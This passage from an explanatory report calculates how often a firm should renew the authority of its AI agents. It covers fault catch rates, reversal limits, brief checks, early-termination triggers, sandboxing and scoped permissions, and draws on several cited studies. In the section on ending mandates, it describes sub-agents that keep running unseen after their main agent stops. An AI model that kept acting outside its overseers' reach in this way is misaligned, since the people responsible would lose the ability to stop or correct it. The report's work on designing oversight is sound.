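cost per day = *c*/*T* + *raT*/2 + *rL*(1 − 10/*T*).

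When *L* is $5,000, the cost is lowest at about 45 days. Once *L* reaches about $9,750, the cost is lowest at 10 days, the reversal limit. The two rules therefore agree if losing the records permanently would cost the firm roughly $10,000 or more. A firm that can't put a price on the loss but is sure it is large can use the reversal limit directly.

Renewing the email agent's mandate every 4.5 days limits how long a fault can keep producing bad messages. But sent messages can't be reversed, however short the interval, so the firm also needs some other protection before each message goes out.

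### The same agents with imperfect reviews

Now suppose each renewal independently catches 60% of faults, and the firm accepts at most a 5% chance of finding a fault too late to reverse it. Four renewals must then fit into the time available for reversal. The accumulation intervals also get shorter, as the retailer's did.

| Agent | Accumulation | Reversal | Shorter of the two | Renewals a year |
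|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | 13 days | 6.25 days | 6.25 days | 58 |
| Emailing the public | 2.9 days | no interval works | 2.9 days | 125 |
| Archiving records | 41 days | 2.5 days | 2.5 days | 146 |

The firm would need 329 renewals a year for three agents, at a cost of about $66,000. The archiving agent, which has the fewest faults and does the least daily harm, would come up for renewal most often.

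These reversal figures are sensitive to the tolerance. With three renewals, 6.4% of faults get through, so a firm that accepted 7% instead of 5% would need only three, and the intervals would rise to 8.3 days for the stock agent and 3.3 days for the archiving agent. Before adding a fourth renewal, the firm should check whether it has a good reason for choosing 5%.

### Taking the shortest limit

The simplest way to combine the rules is to calculate every interval that applies and use the shortest. With perfect reviews, that gives 20 days for the stock agent, 4.5 days for the email agent and 10 days for the archiving agent. Zhang and Zhang likewise use the stricter limits when two grants of authority apply to the same agent. The combined grant covers only the resources and types of action that both allow, and it has the smaller of the two action budgets.

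However, the intervals aren't equally strict. The reversal interval is a limit, because exceeding it puts recovery at risk. The accumulation interval is the point of lowest cost, and missing it by a few days matters little. If the stock agent's manager can renew only every four weeks, the daily cost with perfect reviews rises from $20 to about $21. The better reason to object is that four weeks exceeds the 25-day reversal limit.

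The risk tier is a rough substitute for the accumulation calculation, so a firm with usable estimates of fault rate and harm doesn't need both. It should keep the tier for new agents, for which those estimates are still guesses.

A calendar maximum protects against bad estimates, often at little cost. Suppose a fourth agent only writes internal reports, and its fault rate multiplied by daily harm is $0.01. The square-root formula sets its renewal interval at 200 days. A quarterly maximum would shorten that to 91 days and cost about $240 more a year. If the estimate were 100 times too low, the average fault would last less than half as long with the maximum as without it.

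### Brief checks between full renewals

A firm can also check an agent often without making a full renewal decision each time. For the stock agent, suppose a full renewal costs $200 and catches 60% of faults, while a brief check of a few unusual orders costs $20 and catches 30%.

| Schedule | Average length of a fault | Reviews and harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full renewal every 4 weeks | 33 days | $40 |
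| Full renewal every week | 8 days | $37 |
| Full renewal every 13 days (the best interval without brief checks) | 15 days | $31 |
| Full renewal every 4 weeks, brief check in the other 3 | 15 days | $24 |

The mixed schedule finds faults about as quickly as fortnightly full renewals and costs less. Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes that missing a fault at one check doesn't change the chance of missing it at the next. The brief check should therefore use evidence that the full renewal doesn't, such as a count of what is on the shelves.

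The mixed schedule still fails the reversal test. If a fault begins just after a full renewal, only three brief checks fall within the next 25 days, and there is a 34% chance that all three miss it. To protect the returns as well, the firm would have to make the brief checks more thorough or more frequent.

A brief check also doesn't count as a renewal, because the mandate continues even if nobody does the check. Only a full renewal should extend the expiry date. Otherwise a busy manager could keep an agent running for years on brief checks alone.

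### Ending the mandate early

A firm can also set conditions that bring the next renewal forward. The simplest is a budget. The stock agent's mandate might last 20 days or until it has placed $12,000 of orders, whichever comes first. Zhang and Zhang limit their grants by number of actions instead of by date, and note that a system can use both limits.

A firm could also treat a cluster of blocked actions as a reason for early renewal. Anthropic's auto mode similarly goes back to asking the user for approval once its classifier has blocked three of the coding agent's commands in a row, or twenty in a session. Those two numbers are product settings rather than research findings.

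Material changes are harder to define, because many software updates make no difference to what an agent should be allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates changes that could affect an agent's authority from changes that do. When a change could affect it, the system rechecks the evidence and rules that depend on what changed, and the agent's authority changes only if the recheck gives a different answer. An update to the stock agent's model would therefore prompt a recheck, but not necessarily a new mandate.

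An agent's authority may need to change even if the agent doesn't. In Shajari's example, a firm has tested a trading agent under normal market conditions, and then the market becomes far more volatile. The agent's model, tools and strategy are the same, but the tests no longer show that it is safe to trade alone. Its authority might shrink to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. Something similar could happen with the archiving agent if a customer sued the firm and a court ordered it to preserve records. Deleting out-of-date records, which was acceptable before the order, would then be a serious mistake.

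Shajari's design also covers actions already in a queue. Each permission carries a version number, and the system rejects a queued trade if the agent's authority has changed since the trade was approved. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker. The software rejected outdated trades as intended, but the tests don't measure how much harm it would prevent in use.

How abruptly a firm acts should depend on whether it can undo the agent's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that a system may automatically reassign a failed task if the task is reversible, but should stop at once or refer the problem to a person if the task is irreversible and highly critical. Under that approach, the stock agent could keep placing small orders while someone reviews its mandate, but the email agent should stop sending emails.

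Tomašev and colleagues also warn that too many triggers can make a system unstable, and suggest cooldown periods. They discuss tasks that pass repeatedly between agents, but a firm could have the same problem with renewals. It might leave minor triggers until the next brief check and let only serious ones end the mandate.

Finally, ending the mandate has to stop everything the agent has started. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a main agent that stops while the agents it launched keep running unseen. It recommends that shutting down the main agent also shut down those agents, and that each have its own time limit in case the shutdown doesn't reach it.

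### Why automatic reissue is not renewal

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design for controlling agents that run on a schedule. AgentBound divides authority into two levels, one long-lived and one short-lived.

At the upper level, the owner signs a standing delegation that identifies the agent and sets its maximum scope, how often it runs and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't act on this document directly. Before each run, the software uses it to issue a task delegation, which covers a single task, expires soon afterwards and may have a narrower scope. The task delegation refers to the latest version of the owner's rules for the agent's behaviour, which Kaul and colleagues call a "constitution".

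The lower level has advantages. A thief who steals a task delegation can use it only briefly. If the owner withdraws the standing delegation, the agent can't get authority for its next run. If the firm adds a supplier ban to the rules on Tuesday, the ban applies to Wednesday's run without "manual agent reauthorization or human intervention".

That last advantage is also why the reissue isn't a renewal. Suppose the stock agent runs daily under a standing delegation that lasts a year. It will receive 365 new task delegations, each with a recent date, but the firm will have made only one decision. If the firm no longer wants the agent to order a product but nobody has updated the rules, every task delegation will repeat the old instruction. An auditor who looks only at the dates on the task delegations could easily conclude that the firm reviews the agent every day.

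In AgentBound, the renewal interval is how long the standing delegation lasts. The firm could set it to 20 days for the stock agent and let the software issue authority for each daily run between renewals, but it must prevent the software from also extending the standing delegation. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't yet reported results from it.

### When the shortest limit is too short

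Taking the shortest limit works badly if frequent renewal makes reviewers less careful. Suppose the person who reviews the archiving agent every 2.5 days starts to skim, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. To stay within the 5% tolerance, the firm now needs six renewals in 10 days, or one every 40 hours. If the extra renewals reduce the catch rate further, to 25%, it needs eleven, or one every 22 hours. The firm then does about 400 renewals a year instead of 146, and its records are no safer than it originally intended.

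Nobody has shown that catch rates fall this way when renewals are days apart. But the calculation does show that if the firm bases its interval on an assumed catch rate, it needs to check that assumption.

Reid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a maximum workload for each reviewer, which would also limit how short the interval can get. The firm would track how long reviewers spend on each decision and how many planted errors they find. If the workload exceeded the maximum, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. For example, if the rules require 329 renewals a year and the firm's staff can do only 150 carefully, it would have to take one of these steps rather than change the interval.

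For the archiving agent, several changes would be more effective than another renewal. The table is based on an assumed 60% catch rate and 5% tolerance unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Longest interval | Renewals a year | Yearly cost of renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 days | 146 | $29,200 |
| Cut the response time from 4 days to 1 | 3.25 days | 112 | $22,500 |
| Raise the catch rate to 80% | 5 days | 73 | $14,600 |
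| Keep backups for 60 days | 14 days | 26 | $5,200 |
| Stop the agent deleting anything | 41 days | 9 | $1,800 |

Keeping backups for 60 days is worthwhile if the extra storage costs less than $24,000 a year, which is likely for customer records. It helps less if staff change the records so often that an old copy would be hard to restore.

The firm could narrow the mandate by removing the agent's power to delete. The agent would move old records to an archive, and an employee would approve a list for deletion every few months. The reversal limit would then no longer apply to the agent, leaving only the accumulation interval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such an access setting, which lets an agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. The firm would have to check that the agent couldn't destroy a record by overwriting it. Tomašev and colleagues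 similarly recommend standing permission for routine, reversible work, and permission limited to the current task where the stakes are high.

Narrowing the mandate also helps the email agent. Suppose that restricting it to existing customers and approved templates cuts the harm from a fault from $1,000 a day to $250. With perfect reviews, the best interval doubles to about 9 days, and the total cost of reviews and harm halves from $89 a day to $45. Renewing the original mandate twice as often would instead raise the cost to $112. The restriction is worth making if the lost usefulness costs the firm less than $45 a day. Sent messages still can't be reversed, so a person should approve any message outside the templates before it is sent.

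Some evidence suggests that a tighter boundary reduces the number of approvals. Anthropic put its coding agent in a sandbox, where it could read files and change those in its workspace but had no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure how many faults users caught. Anthropic argues that a tight boundary makes it safe to relax oversight, and that a firm can use an agent much more widely if the agent has read-only access to a database.

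*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system meant to let users set such boundaries as they work. It might offer a choice between letting an agent search one file and letting it search the whole sales folder. If the user allows the folder, later searches inside it need no prompt, but searching the user's entire home directory requires a new decision. In 50 recorded agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 attempts to cross a boundary. In a separate test, 16 people granted lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting permission for a whole tool under the ordinary system. The test was small and concerned individual actions, but it suggests that people will choose narrower permissions if the screen offers them.

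ConLeash turns each answer into a reusable rule, so permissions can build up over time. A full renewal is a good time to review them and remove those the agent no longer needs.

A mandate can also be too narrow. Zhang and Zhang warn that a narrow mandate that never changes will eventually stop a useful agent from finishing its work, or bring back tiring, repeated confirmations. If the stock agent may buy only products on a fixed list, the agent will ask for permission whenever a wholesaler renames one. The firm can detect this by counting how many requests between renewals turned out to be harmless. If most of those concern renamed products, the firm can allow such purchases at the next renewal and keep the other restrictions.
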